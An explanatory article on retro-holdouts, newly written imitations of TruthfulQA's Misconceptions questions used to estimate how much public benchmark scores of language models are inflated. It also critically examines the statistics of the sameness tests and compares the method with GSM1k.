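# Retro-holdouts: measuring benchmark inflation with test sets built after the fact

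## Why build a held-out test set after the fact

A retro-holdout is a set of test questions that researchers write to closely imitate an existing public benchmark. They use it to check whether language models do better on the public questions than on new ones of the same kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Most benchmarks are public on the web, where developers also collect training text, and a high score brings a developer publicity. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) proposed the retro-holdout to measure how much these conditions have raised scores. Its test case was one category of *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark about common falsehoods.

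### How a public benchmark loses its value

The simplest way for a benchmark score to become inflated is for the questions and answers to end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A model trained on the answers can repeat them without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Haimes and colleagues cite an experiment by Deng and colleagues, who hid one wrong answer in each of a set of TruthfulQA entries and asked models to restore it. GPT-4 produced the exact wording in 12% of cases, ChatGPT in 10% and the open model Mistral 7B in 15%. Wrong answers suit this test because a model can't use knowledge of the world to work out which falsehood a benchmark's author wrote down. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because some entries are so formulaic (brain plasticity stops "after adolescence", "after childhood", "at 25") that a model might guess the missing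 option from the others.

Developers can search their training data for a benchmark's text and delete what they find, often by looking for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source, reasonably points out that such a filter catches the benchmark file but misses every paraphrase. For example, TruthfulQA includes the question "How long is a goldfish's memory?", and Lin and colleagues also reworded it to ask how long a goldfish remembers something. GPT-3 gave the three-second myth both times. A training document with the second wording and the right answer would help a model answer the first, but a search for long shared runs of words would miss it. Reworded copies of a factual benchmark are also hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge, because Lin and colleagues took many of their true answers straight from Wikipedia.

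A benchmark can also influence a model that was never trained on its questions. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release. *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets* (Haimes, Philippon and colleagues, 2023) mentions picking the checkpoint with the best benchmark score, and also tuning the training settings against the benchmark. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a long-run accuracy of 70% on a certain kind of question, and a developer tests them on 100 such questions. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best of the ten scores is about 7 points too high on average. This calculation treats the checkpoints' errors as independent. Checkpoints from one training run make mostly the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the score. Training data can also resemble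 a benchmark without copying it. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, written by TruthfulQA's creators, notes that the benchmark, or questions inspired by it, may be a target when developers refine a model after its main training.

Contamination concerns training data, but Haimes and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation gaming" for any process, deliberate or not, that opens a systematic gap between benchmark score and practical usefulness. A company that releases its best-scoring checkpoint is gaming the evaluation in this sense, even if its training data are clean and nobody there meant any harm. A holdout is a random part of a dataset that stays hidden from developers. If a teacher writes 200 questions, hands out 100 at random as practice and keeps the rest for the exam, the exam questions are a holdout. Benchmark inflation is a model's accuracy on the public benchmark minus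 its accuracy on a holdout, in percentage points. A model that gets 80% on the benchmark and 70% on the holdout has an inflation of 10 points.

Gaming and inflation are not quite the same. The definition of gaming refers to practical usefulness, whereas inflation compares scores on two sets of the same sort of question. A model might have zero inflation, answering trivia about misconceptions equally well on both sets, and still mislead people about their medication. Lin and colleagues warn that a strong TruthfulQA score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

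### Two samples from one source

Most benchmark makers publish the whole benchmark, so there is no hidden portion to compare with the public one. A retro-holdout is a substitute for that hidden portion, built after the fact.

Let the public set contain $n_p$ questions from a distribution $D_p$, and the new set $n_h$ questions from a distribution $D_h$. "Distribution" is an idealisation here. It stands for whatever process produced the questions, which for TruthfulQA was three people thinking up misconceptions and phrasing them in a certain style. Let $a_p$ and $a_h$ be the shares of the two sets that a model answers correctly. If $D_p = D_h$, and if nothing about the model depends on which particular questions landed in either set, then both shares estimate the same underlying accuracy $a$, and they differ only by the luck of the draw. The standard error of the difference is

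$$\sqrt{a(1-a)\left(\frac{1}{n_p}+\frac{1}{n_h}\right)}.$$

For two sets of 100 questions and a model with $a = 0.8$, this comes to 5.7 points, so chance would produce a gap of more than about 11 points in either direction less than 5% of the time. Haimes and colleagues give a cruder bound. If $a_p$ lies within $u_p$ of the true accuracy with 99.5% confidence, and $a_h$ within $u_h$, then the two lie within $u_p + u_h$ of each other with 99% confidence. They write that anything beyond this margin "must be due to direct or indirect exposure to the public data". In the same example the margin is about 22 points. By either calculation, small benchmarks can only reveal large inflation.

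This is an argument by elimination, and it leans heavily on $D_p = D_h$. Write $A_p$ and $A_h$ for the accuracies that the model would have had on the two kinds of question if the benchmark had never influenced it. Then

$$\text{expected gap} = (A_p - A_h) + e,$$

where $e$ is the effect of exposure on the public score over and above its effect on the new one. (If exposure makes a model better at both sets, the shared part cancels out.) With a true holdout the bracket is zero by construction, since a lottery decided which question went where. With a retro-holdout, other people wrote the new questions, years later, and the bracket is zero only if they imitated the originals well enough. Haimes and colleagues try to establish this with four statistical tests of sameness.

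### TruthfulQA and its two types of question

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote all of them to draw out "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that a model produces because people often write them. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Nothing in particular happens, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that you may develop arthritis. With its best prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

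The original task was to write an answer freely. A multiple-choice version, MC1, takes less work to score and gives each question one correct answer and, typically, four or five wrong ones. The first implementation computed the probability the model assigned to each answer and took the highest as its choice. Companies that sell access to their models often no longer supply these probabilities, so Haimes and colleagues list all the options and have the model pick one. This format may let a model eliminate options by their wording alone.

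The questions also come in two types. For the adversarial questions, Lin and colleagues tested drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 non-adversarial questions, which they did not test on the model. GPT-3's average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.209 over the whole benchmark and 0.284 on the non-adversarial questions, which implies about 0.14 on the adversarial ones. The same calculation for GPT-J, a similar model from another developer, gives 0.24 on the adversarial questions, against 0.29 on the non-adversarial ones. The largest UnifiedQA model did no worse on the adversarial questions (0.40 against 0.38). So much of what makes the adversarial questions hard is specific to the model used to filter them.

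This makes the adversarial questions hard to imitate. To be as hard for GPT-3, new questions written without the filter would have to be harder in general. Later models would then do worse on the new set than on the public one even if they had never seen the public questions. Running the new questions through the same filter would fix this, but that is no longer possible. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) that the original GPT-3 models would go offline on January 4, 2024. Haimes and colleagues therefore dropped the adversarial questions and used only the non-adversarial ones.

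### The hackathon of November 2023

The project began at a weekend-style research hackathon on AI safety, one of several run by Apart Research. Jacob Haimes, Lucie Philippon, Alice Rigg and Cenny Wenner entered as a team and won first place. Into AI Safety made recordings of their meetings into a podcast series, *HACKATHON*, in which "retroactive holdout datasets" is one of two pitches they discuss.

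Their target was TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category, 100 questions of both types, and they built two imitations of it. For one, they wrote 24 questions by hand from Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions and a well-sourced infographic. For the other, they showed GPT-4 five TruthfulQA entries at a time and told it to continue the list, then removed faulty items and near-duplicates. This gave 99 questions. They scored an older model, davinci-002, on these and dropped 27 at random from among those it had got right, or from among those it had got wrong, until its score matched its score on the public set. Haimes and colleagues report these results:

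| Model | Public set (100 questions) | Hand-written (24) | Written by GPT-4 (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 36% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86% | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 93% | 75% | 93% |

The newest GPT-4 scored the same on the public and generated test sets, and 18 points lower on the hand-written one. The team judged the 18-point difference not statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 had probably not gamed the benchmark, but called this conclusion weak.

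They named no significance test. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for comparing two proportions in small samples, gives p ≈ 0.02 for 18 right out of 24 against 93 out of 100, which would normally count as significant. It would be a mistake to make much of this. The comparison is one of several in the table, and a correction for that would take p back above 5%. Each hand-written question is worth more than 4 points, and a score of 75% on 24 questions is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 88%. (The 68% in the table matches no whole number of questions out of 24, so there may also be a slip in the scoring.)

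Even a solid gap would not have established its cause, because the team had little evidence that the hand-written questions were as hard as the public ones. Their evidence was that davinci-002 scored 33% on the hand-written questions and 36% on the public ones, but the 33% was 8 right out of 24, which fits a true accuracy anywhere from 18% to 53%. The team also wrongly described davinci-002 as released before TruthfulQA. OpenAI released it in 2023 to replace the original GPT-3. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page gives its knowledge cutoff as September 1, 2021, the month TruthfulQA appeared, so the model was probably not trained on the benchmark, though the margin is narrow.

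GPT-3.5 got 88% of the generated set right, compared with 64% of the public set and 63% of the hand-written one. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one between the generated and public sets less than once in a thousand times. That difference would mean benchmark inflation of minus 24 points, which makes no sense as an effect of exposure, so the generated questions must have been easier for a modern chat model. Matching davinci-002's score didn't prevent this, because dropping questions until one weak model scores 36% sets the average for that model but doesn't show how a stronger one will do.

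We can only guess why the questions came out easy. GPT-4 presumably wrote about misconceptions it understood well, and models from the same company are likely to understand the same ones. GPT-4 may also have drawn on TruthfulQA, if it had seen the benchmark. Either way, the tie at 93% is poor evidence that GPT-4 was uncontaminated, because a model with an uninflated public score should do better on an easier set, at least until its score nears 100%.

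### From the hackathon to the preprint

Haimes and Wenner continued the work at Apart Research with five new co-authors, and this time they did not use language models to write questions. In 2024 they presented an extended abstract, also titled *Benchmark Inflation*, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covers twenty models and reports scores inflated by more than 10 points for some of them. The summary on ICML's page gives 16 models and a maximum inflation of 10 points. It also attributes the gap "solely" to the benchmark being public, but later versions omit "solely".

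Haimes and colleagues published the full preprint in October 2024. They renamed the new question set from Retro-TruthfulQA to the more accurate Retro-Misconceptions, and found that the largest inflation among the twenty models was 16 points. GPT-3.5, which had shown a one-point gap on the 24 hand-written questions, showed a gap of 13.1 points. They now concluded that evaluation gaming is "undeniably occurring", in OpenAI's GPT models as well as in others.

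## How the new questions are written and tested for sameness

To build a retro-holdout, Haimes and colleagues write new entries that follow the patterns of the public set, then revise them until none of their four tests detects a difference between the two sets.

### Writing the imitations

Under the guide in the preprint, every writer starts by stating in one sentence which failure the target benchmark tests for, and by finding at least three broad patterns and three small ones in its entries. In TruthfulQA, the broad patterns include a Western slant and a few formulaic entries per category that repeat almost the same question and options. On a smaller scale, many questions begin with "What happens if", many options begin with "Yes," or "No,", and the option "I have no comment" is almost always correct where it appears.

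Writers also note when the benchmark came out, so that no new entry relies on a later discovery or cultural reference. They look for its mistakes too, because the new set should contain similar ones. If the new set had cleaner answers, a capable model would score higher on it, and the comparison would understate inflation. When Lin and colleagues had two outsiders check samples of TruthfulQA's questions, the results suggested disagreement with 6–7% of the reference answers, though Lin's team suspected that the checkers had made some of the errors.

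For each new entry, a writer draws a target entry at random, without replacement, and uses it as a template. The new entry should stay close to the template's topic and sentence structure without copying it. Haimes and colleagues say it is valuable to match the number of answer options, because it affects both the difficulty test and the classifier test described below. For a trivia benchmark, they recommend collecting facts from many sources first, since every entry needs a fact that appears nowhere else in either set. TruthfulQA's creators chose their popular misconceptions first, so the writers of the new set had to choose from what was left. If the remaining misconceptions are more obscure, the new set will be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure.

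Writing the questions without language models kept a model's habits out of them. This took the team a lot of time, but later evidence supports the choice, as does the hackathon's overly easy GPT-4 set. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect whether a developer had trained a model on a given collection of texts. This requires comparable texts that the model has never seen, which they tried to generate. They measured how closely the generated texts resembled the originals with a classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random generated text as more likely to be generated than a random original (50% is guessing). GPT-4's paraphrases gave an AUC of 99.0%, partly because GPT-4 overuses words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The best method, a model fine-tuned on the author's own texts to complete short passages,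 lowered this to 52.2%. On 16 other kinds of text the same approach gave between 51% and 61%, so the generated text usually stayed slightly detectable.

### Revising with word counts and plots

Haimes and colleagues report in the workshop abstract that the first version of the new set failed and that they built several tools to find out why. One highlights the words that a classifier relies on to tell the sets apart, but it was less useful than they had hoped because the classifier often put most weight on full stops. They switched to counting how often each word and word pair appeared in each set, and how many entries contained it.

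The other tools use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For example, the TruthfulQA entries on "one thing that only human beings can do" and "a trait that makes humans unique" have nearly the same options and a similarity of 0.76. The entry on brain plasticity and one about Steve Jobs have a similarity of −0.04.

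A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings shows topics that one set covers and the other misses. A second tool lists the ten most similar pairs in each set, and a histogram shows the similarities of all pairs. An early histogram showed that the public entries resembled one another slightly more than the new ones did, so the team went back to the word counts. Repeated small edits can damage a sentence, so the guide recommends that someone who did not make the edits read the final version.

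### The four tests

Each of the four tests has the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. A test rejects this hypothesis if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true, is below 5%. Haimes and colleagues call a new set "sufficiently indistinguishable" from its target if none of the tests rejects the hypothesis, and Retro-Misconceptions met this standard.

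The **difficulty** test uses models trained before TruthfulQA came out. The null hypothesis is that such a model is equally likely to answer correctly on either set. The gaps were −1.3 points for GPT-NeoX 20B, −1.2 for Babbage-002 and −3.3 for Davinci-002, all with p-values of at least 50%. (Haimes and colleagues don't say which score they subtracted from which.) Because these models score poorly, the team also tried letting them choose several answers, showing them five example questions, and adding the "helpful" prompt that Lin and colleagues used to encourage truthful answers. The workshop abstract also mentions a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. To pass, every resulting pair of scores had to fall within a 95% confidence band around equality.

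**Prediction accuracy.** The team fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for classifying text, to label entries as old or new. They split each set into five parts, trained BERT on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. If the sets share a distribution, BERT should be right 50% of the time. It was right 53.7% of the time, with a p-value of 47.4%.

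The human distinguishability test measures whether people can tell the new entries from TruthfulQA entries. Twenty-three paid participants each saw ten labelled entries from each set. They then made ten choices, each time trying to pick the one new entry from a group of three. They were right in 31.3% of the 230 choices, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 28.0% on a variant of the task.

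The semantic similarity check uses the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of entries within a set. A permutation test compares this mean with the means obtained by randomly reassigning entries to the sets.

A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose the public set and the new set have three entries each. Two of the public entries are formulaic twins with a similarity of 0.8, two of the new entries have a similarity of 0.5, and every other pair, within or across the sets, has 0.2. The means are then

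$$\frac{0.8+0.2+0.2}{3}=0.4 \quad\text{(public)}, \qquad \frac{0.5+0.2+0.2}{3}=0.3 \quad\text{(new)}.$$

There are 20 ways to draw three entries from the pooled six. Four draws contain both twins and have a mean of 0.4, four contain the looser pair and have a mean of 0.3, and the other twelve have a mean of 0.2. Four of the 20 draws are at least as alike as the public set, which gives it a value of 20%. Eight are at least as alike as the new set, which gives it a value of 40%. Neither value is unusual, so the test does not reject.

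Real sets can be split in far too many ways to list, so Haimes and colleagues drew 10,000 splits at random. They got 6.67% for the public set and 93.48% for the new one. Interpreted as in the example, these values mean that the public questions still resembled one another more than the new ones did, as they had in the early histogram. They do not suggest that the sets cover different topics. If they did, both values would be low, because the questions within each set would be more alike than those in a mixture of the two.

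### Failing to find a difference

When a test finds no significant difference between two sets, the sets may be identical, or there may be too little data to detect a difference. Singh (2026) makes this point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* about claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, noting that nothing is detectable with a small enough evaluation.

The human test would probably have passed a new set even if people could recognise its entries in somewhat fewer than one group out of nine. Guessing gives about 77 correct choices out of 230, and a one-sided test at the 5% level needs roughly 89 to reject. To have an 80% chance of reaching 89, participants would need a true hit rate of about 41%. A person can reach that rate by recognising the new entry in one group out of nine and guessing in the rest.

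An equivalence test requires evidence that the two question sets are similar, rather than assuming it. The researcher sets the largest tolerable difference in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large. The test usually consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. In practice, a 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the chosen margin. With too little data, the new set therefore fails, whereas it would have passed an ordinary test.

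*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses this method. Its makers wanted the two language versions to be equally hard and set a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that they could usefully compare met it. An ordinary test detected a difference between the languages for four of these models, but the difference was at most 4.8 points. The paper calls the versions "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". Such a set would fail the rule for retro-holdouts, although a difference of that size might do little harm.

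Retro-Misconceptions does well on the human test. Participants chose correctly in 31.3% of 230 choices, so we can be 95% confident that the true hit rate was below about 36%, only 3 points above guessing. This treats the choices as independent, although each participant made ten of them. The participants were crowd workers who had seen ten examples of each kind, so a careful expert might have done better.

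The difficulty test gives little evidence that the two sets are equally hard. Haimes and colleagues report a gap of −3.3 ± 8.0 points for Davinci-002. The target set has fewer than 100 questions, and even with 100 in each set the standard error of the gap would be about 7 points, so the ±8.0 must be roughly one standard error, not a 95% margin. An ordinary test would therefore reject equal difficulty only if the gap exceeded about 16 points, which is as large as the largest inflation the team later reported. The 90% interval runs from about −16 to +10, so it does not fit within a 10-point margin, and neither does Babbage-002's. GPT-NeoX's reported uncertainty is much smaller, at ±2.8 points, but it matches the variation in the model's TruthfulQA score when the team reran the evaluation, so it probably omits the variation from which questions the writers happened to choose.

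The measured gaps are all small, which is better evidence than the passed test alone. But the three models and their aided versions all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent confirmations.

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions that an equivalence test needs. When the two sets contain different questions, and the true difference is zero, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2},$$

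where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $m$ is the margin. For a model with 36% accuracy and a margin of 10 points, this gives about 285 questions per set. Even this is a little optimistic, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. An 80% chance of that requires about 395. Halving the margin to 5 points multiplies these numbers by four. The Misconceptions category is simply too small for this, and a researcher who wanted a proper equivalence test would have to imitate a much larger part of TruthfulQA.

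BERT's result is also weaker evidence of sameness than it looks. An accuracy of 53.7% with a p-value of 47.4% fits a total of only about 95 to 125 entries. With 120 entries, the true accuracy would have to be around 63% for the test to have an 80% chance of rejecting sameness, and a classifier trained on so few examples may not reach that accuracy even if the sets differ. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 texts. When they tried several classifiers on the same data, BERT reached an AUC of 51.2% and a small two-layer network reached 53.3%, so BERT may not be the most sensitive choice.

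*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a similar requirement for reference sets: someone who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Braun thinks a newly written imitation meets this requirement only approximately, and that how closely depends on whether the writers matched everything that matters. Braun's check gives a classifier several kinds of evidence at once, including short character sequences, length, punctuation and how well an unrelated language model predicts the text. Running the check on Retro-Misconceptions would take little effort.

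Small differences between two sets of texts can also matter. Zhao and colleagues split one blogger's posts at random and tested whether a model had trained on posts that it had never seen. A text classifier could barely separate the two groups (an AUC of 52.0% in one case), yet the standard detection method wrongly reported training, with a p-value of 0.002. That method measures how predictable a text is to the model, which is more sensitive than the share of correct answers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to retro-holdouts. To correct for such differences, Zhao and colleagues measure how well a classifier separates the texts by wording alone, and count only the additional separation that the model's outputs provide. Retro-holdouts have no comparable correction for any difference that remains after the tests.

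### Revising until the tests pass

A p-value of 5% has its usual meaning if the researcher runs the test once. Haimes and colleagues ran their tests, changed the questions and ran them again, and they do not report how many versions they tried. Suppose a flawed set has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt. After five independent attempts, there is a 67% chance that at least one version passes. The real figure would be lower because successive versions share most of their questions. Many of the revisions surely did make the sets more alike, but mainly in the respects that the tests and tools measure. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until its benchmark score is high has the same problem. The team could have held back one test, perhaps with new participants and a different classifier, and run it once on the finished set.

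The workshop abstract requires both permutation values to lie between 5% and 95%, and the reported values, 6.67% and 93.48%, are only just inside that range. This looks like the result of revising the questions only until they passed, since a team that stops once a value crosses the limit will tend to end up near it. The reported uncertainty of ±1.86 points extends past the limit, though with 10,000 random splits it should be closer to ±0.6.

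The preprint defines a more lenient test, with a two-sided p-value that counts the splits at least as far from the average in either direction. But it reports the same two numbers as the workshop abstract, so they are presumably still one-sided. If the distribution is roughly symmetric, 6.67% in one tail corresponds to a two-sided value of about 13%, which is above 5%. A true holdout would then produce values this extreme about one time in eight. This is weak evidence of a difference, and I would not reject the set because of it.

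### What the text tests leave out

For the semantic test, each entry consists of the question and all its options in alphabetical order, with no mark on the correct one. Changing the answer key of the entire new set would therefore leave every embedding the same. The sample entry that Haimes and colleagues show for their BERT tool has the same format.

Only the difficulty test, of the four, clearly depends on the answer key, and this limitation could affect scores. In TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" is almost always right where it appears. If a new set used the phrase equally often but as a wrong answer, its word counts and embeddings would match the original, yet a model that had learned to favour cautious answers would do much worse on it. The writers knew about this pattern and presumably kept it, but they may have missed subtler ones, such as how often the correct option is the longest.

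### Old models and hard questions

This test relies heavily on the old models, which are weak. When Lin and colleagues tested the models of 2021 on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task, none did significantly better than random guessing. A model that guesses will get similar scores on hard questions and very hard ones.

Haimes and colleagues illustrate the problem with an elementary school pupil who takes two mathematics tests. One covers every school year up to the twelfth, while the other covers the years up to the eighth and then skips to university mathematics. The pupil will probably get similar scores on both, although the second test is much harder for anyone who has finished school.

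The same thing could happen here. Suppose 20% of the questions in each set are easy, and the other 80% are hard in the public set and very hard in the new one. An old model answers the easy questions correctly and guesses the rest with 20% accuracy, so it scores 36% on both sets. A modern model correctly answers all the easy questions, 90% of the hard ones and 70% of the very hard ones, so it scores 92% on the public set and 76% on the new one. The difficulty test would show no gap, and the modern model would appear to have 16 points of benchmark inflation even though it had never seen the benchmark.

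Haimes and colleagues reply that they made the old models more capable with the aids described above, and that the scores on the two sets should agree whichever aid they use. This helps to some extent, because example questions and a better prompt can bring out knowledge that a model wouldn't otherwise use, which extends the test to somewhat harder questions. Letting a model choose several answers is less convincing. It can reveal partial knowledge, but it also raises the score of a model that is only guessing, by the same amount on both sets.

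Haimes and colleagues recognise that stronger models would be better. They write that with access to many models of varying ability, the difficulty test and a simple human assessment would probably be enough. In the slides for a talk, they mark capable models from before TruthfulQA as unavailable. To get around this, one could train a strong new model only on text from before September 2021, but that would cost far more than the computing for their whole project, which came to less than $1,000.

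## What the comparison of twenty models found

With the new questions finished, Haimes and colleagues ran twenty language models from 2023 and 2024 on both sets and compared the scores.

### Scoring the answers

TruthfulQA's original scoring, which picks the most probable option, can't be used with many commercial models. It also penalises long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a model gives each word of a ten-word answer a probability of 50% and each word of a five-word answer 40%, the long answer has a probability of about 0.1% and the short one 1%, so the short one is chosen even though each of its words was less likely.

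Haimes and colleagues instead show the model a question with all its options and ask it to repeat one of them exactly. They keep only the first line of the reply, because some models add further questions. If that line matches no option, they ask again with the options numbered, and then lettered. The options start in alphabetical order and move by one place after each attempt, so a model can't gain much by favouring a certain position.

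A model's replies to the same question vary, so the team collects at least five and continues until one option leads by three. If no option has that lead after 100 attempts, they take the one with the most votes. For example, if a model picks the right option on 60% of attempts and the same wrong one on the other 40%, this rule marks it correct about 78% of the time. In the workshop abstract, Haimes and colleagues required at least ten attempts and marked unresolved questions as wrong.

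The same rule applies to both sets, so it shouldn't favour either. The extra attempts help establish how a model answers a particular question, but they don't add questions, and the small number of questions is the main limit on precision here.

### The size of the gaps

The largest benchmark inflation among the twenty models was 16 points. Inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Haimes and colleagues give exact figures for these three models and chart the results for all twenty, with a p-value for each. They report inflation in commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, and in open models such as Mistral, Gemma and Phi-2, which anyone can download. On a poster, they called the results preliminary and singled out GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 1.1 for their large gaps.

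These figures are now dated. Parts of the new test set went online at the start of 2024, so the team considers it reliable only for models whose training data end before then, which excludes today's leading models.

### How much could be chance

Haimes and colleagues don't state how many questions either set contains. BERT's result on the classifier test is consistent with about 95 to 125 questions across both sets, or roughly 50 to 60 in each if they are about the same size.

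As a hypothetical example, take two sets of 50 and a model that gets 85% of the public questions right and 72% of the new ones. This gap is about as large as GPT-3.5's. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{50}+\frac{0.72\times0.28}{50}}\approx 0.081,$$

or 8.1 points, so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance would produce one at least this large about 11% of the time.

The team calculated the p-values in their chart with Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on a normal approximation. The test needs whole numbers, so suppose the model gets 43 of the 50 public questions right and 36 of the 50 new ones. It then has 7 wrong answers in the public set and 14 in the new one. If the model is equally good at both sets, these 21 wrong answers are equally likely to fall on any 21 of the 100 questions. The test adds up the probabilities of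 all splits at least as uneven as 7 and 14, which gives a p-value of 14%. With the same total of wrong answers, the gap would have to reach 18 points (6 wrong against 15) before the p-value fell below 5%.

Whether a gap of 16 points is significant depends on the model's accuracy, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. With 50 questions per set, 48 right against 40 gives a p-value of 3%, but 40 against 32 gives 12%.

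Testing twenty models also raises the chance of at least one false positive. Even if none of the models had any inflation, we would expect about one p-value below 5%, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one. The real figures are somewhat lower because Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. The Bonferroni correction deals with this problem by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% here.

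*MathConstruct* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, compared the scores of 12 models on its original problems and on reworded versions. OpenAI's o1-mini showed a gap of 4.0 ± 3.6 points, which was significant before the correction but not after it. Retro-Misconceptions would have a similar difficulty. With 50 questions per set, a gap of 16 points cannot pass the corrected threshold, even if the model answers every public question correctly.

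The Bonferroni correction sets a strict standard for each model but doesn't account for the pattern across models. Several gaps in the same direction are better evidence than one, but they aren't independent, because all the models answered the same questions. If the new set includes four questions about obscure facts that most models miss, most models will lose 8 points.

Testing more models reduces the uncertainty in the average gap less when the models tend to miss the same questions. Suppose the twenty models average 80% on two sets of 50 questions. If they all miss the same questions, the standard error of their average gap is 8 points, the same as for a single model. If every question is equally hard and the models' mistakes are unrelated, it is only 1.8 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. The mistakes probably overlap a lot, since the workshop abstract's list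 includes four OpenAI models, four versions of Gemma and three versions of Claude 3.

It would be better to treat the questions as the sample. The team could calculate the share of models that answered each question correctly, then compare the average share in the two sets. This needs only the answers they already collected, and would show whether the overall gap is larger than chance differences between the questions can explain.

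### A comparison with memorised wrong answers

Haimes and colleagues also compared three of their inflation figures with the results of Deng and colleagues, who had hidden a wrong answer in TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in.

| Model | Wrong answers restored exactly | Benchmark inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 12% | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 10% | 13.1 |

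*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which applies the test to another benchmark, puts the chance of guessing the exact wording at about 0%. Haimes and colleagues expected models with more exact matches to have more inflation, but the three models they tested rank in the opposite order. They rightly draw no conclusion from so few models. If the two measures were unrelated, three models would still rank in reverse order one time in six. The inflation figures also differ by less than 5 points, while each probably has a standard error of around 8 points, so their order is uncertain.

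The two studies may also have tested different model versions. Haimes and colleagues note that Deng's team did not report a model version. The workshop abstract lists Mistral 7B version 0.3, which came out after Deng's study.

There is also no reason to expect a very close relationship between restoring wrong options and inflation. A model must remember a wrong option's wording to restore it, whereas inflation requires exposure to change which answer the model chooses. Braun cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorise test items without answering them any better. A model could also learn the right answers from a reworded copy and fail to restore any wrong ones.

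Other researchers have since used the same test on more models. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) flagged Gemma 7B as contaminated with TruthfulQA, based on word overlap with the hidden option instead of exact matches. Gemma 7B is on the workshop abstract's list, so it would be easy to add to the comparison, but four models would still be too few.

### GSM1k, a larger imitation

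The closest parallel to Retro-Misconceptions is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built it to imitate OpenAI's benchmark GSM8K and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

The team hired people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

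The checks on GSM1k resemble those for retro-holdouts. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. A one-sided test gives a p-value just above 5%. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX 20B, scored about the same on both sets, though results from such weak models provide little information about the harder problems.

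In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points on the new problems, the figure Haimes and colleagues cite. The latest version, from November 2024, reduces the maximum to 8 points. By then the team had raised the limit on answer length because the old one had cut off some answers, which may explain part of the change.

An 8-point drop on GSM1k is stronger statistical evidence than a 16-point drop on Retro-Misconceptions. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so for a model with 80% accuracy the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, and an 8-point gap is five standard errors. A 16-point gap between two sets of 50 questions is only two standard errors.

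The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families. Even these models had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, whereas Haimes and colleagues found inflation in GPT and Claude on TruthfulQA. Both results could be right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve new arithmetic problems even if they have seen GSM8K, but reasoning helps less with trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't derive it.

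Zhang's team also had enough models for a more useful comparison between memorization and score gaps. The probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of its score drop (p = 0.03). But one Mistral model trained for mathematics had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models assigned it a high probability and showed almost no drop. The Llemma models' public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, so a little contamination does not necessarily raise a score.

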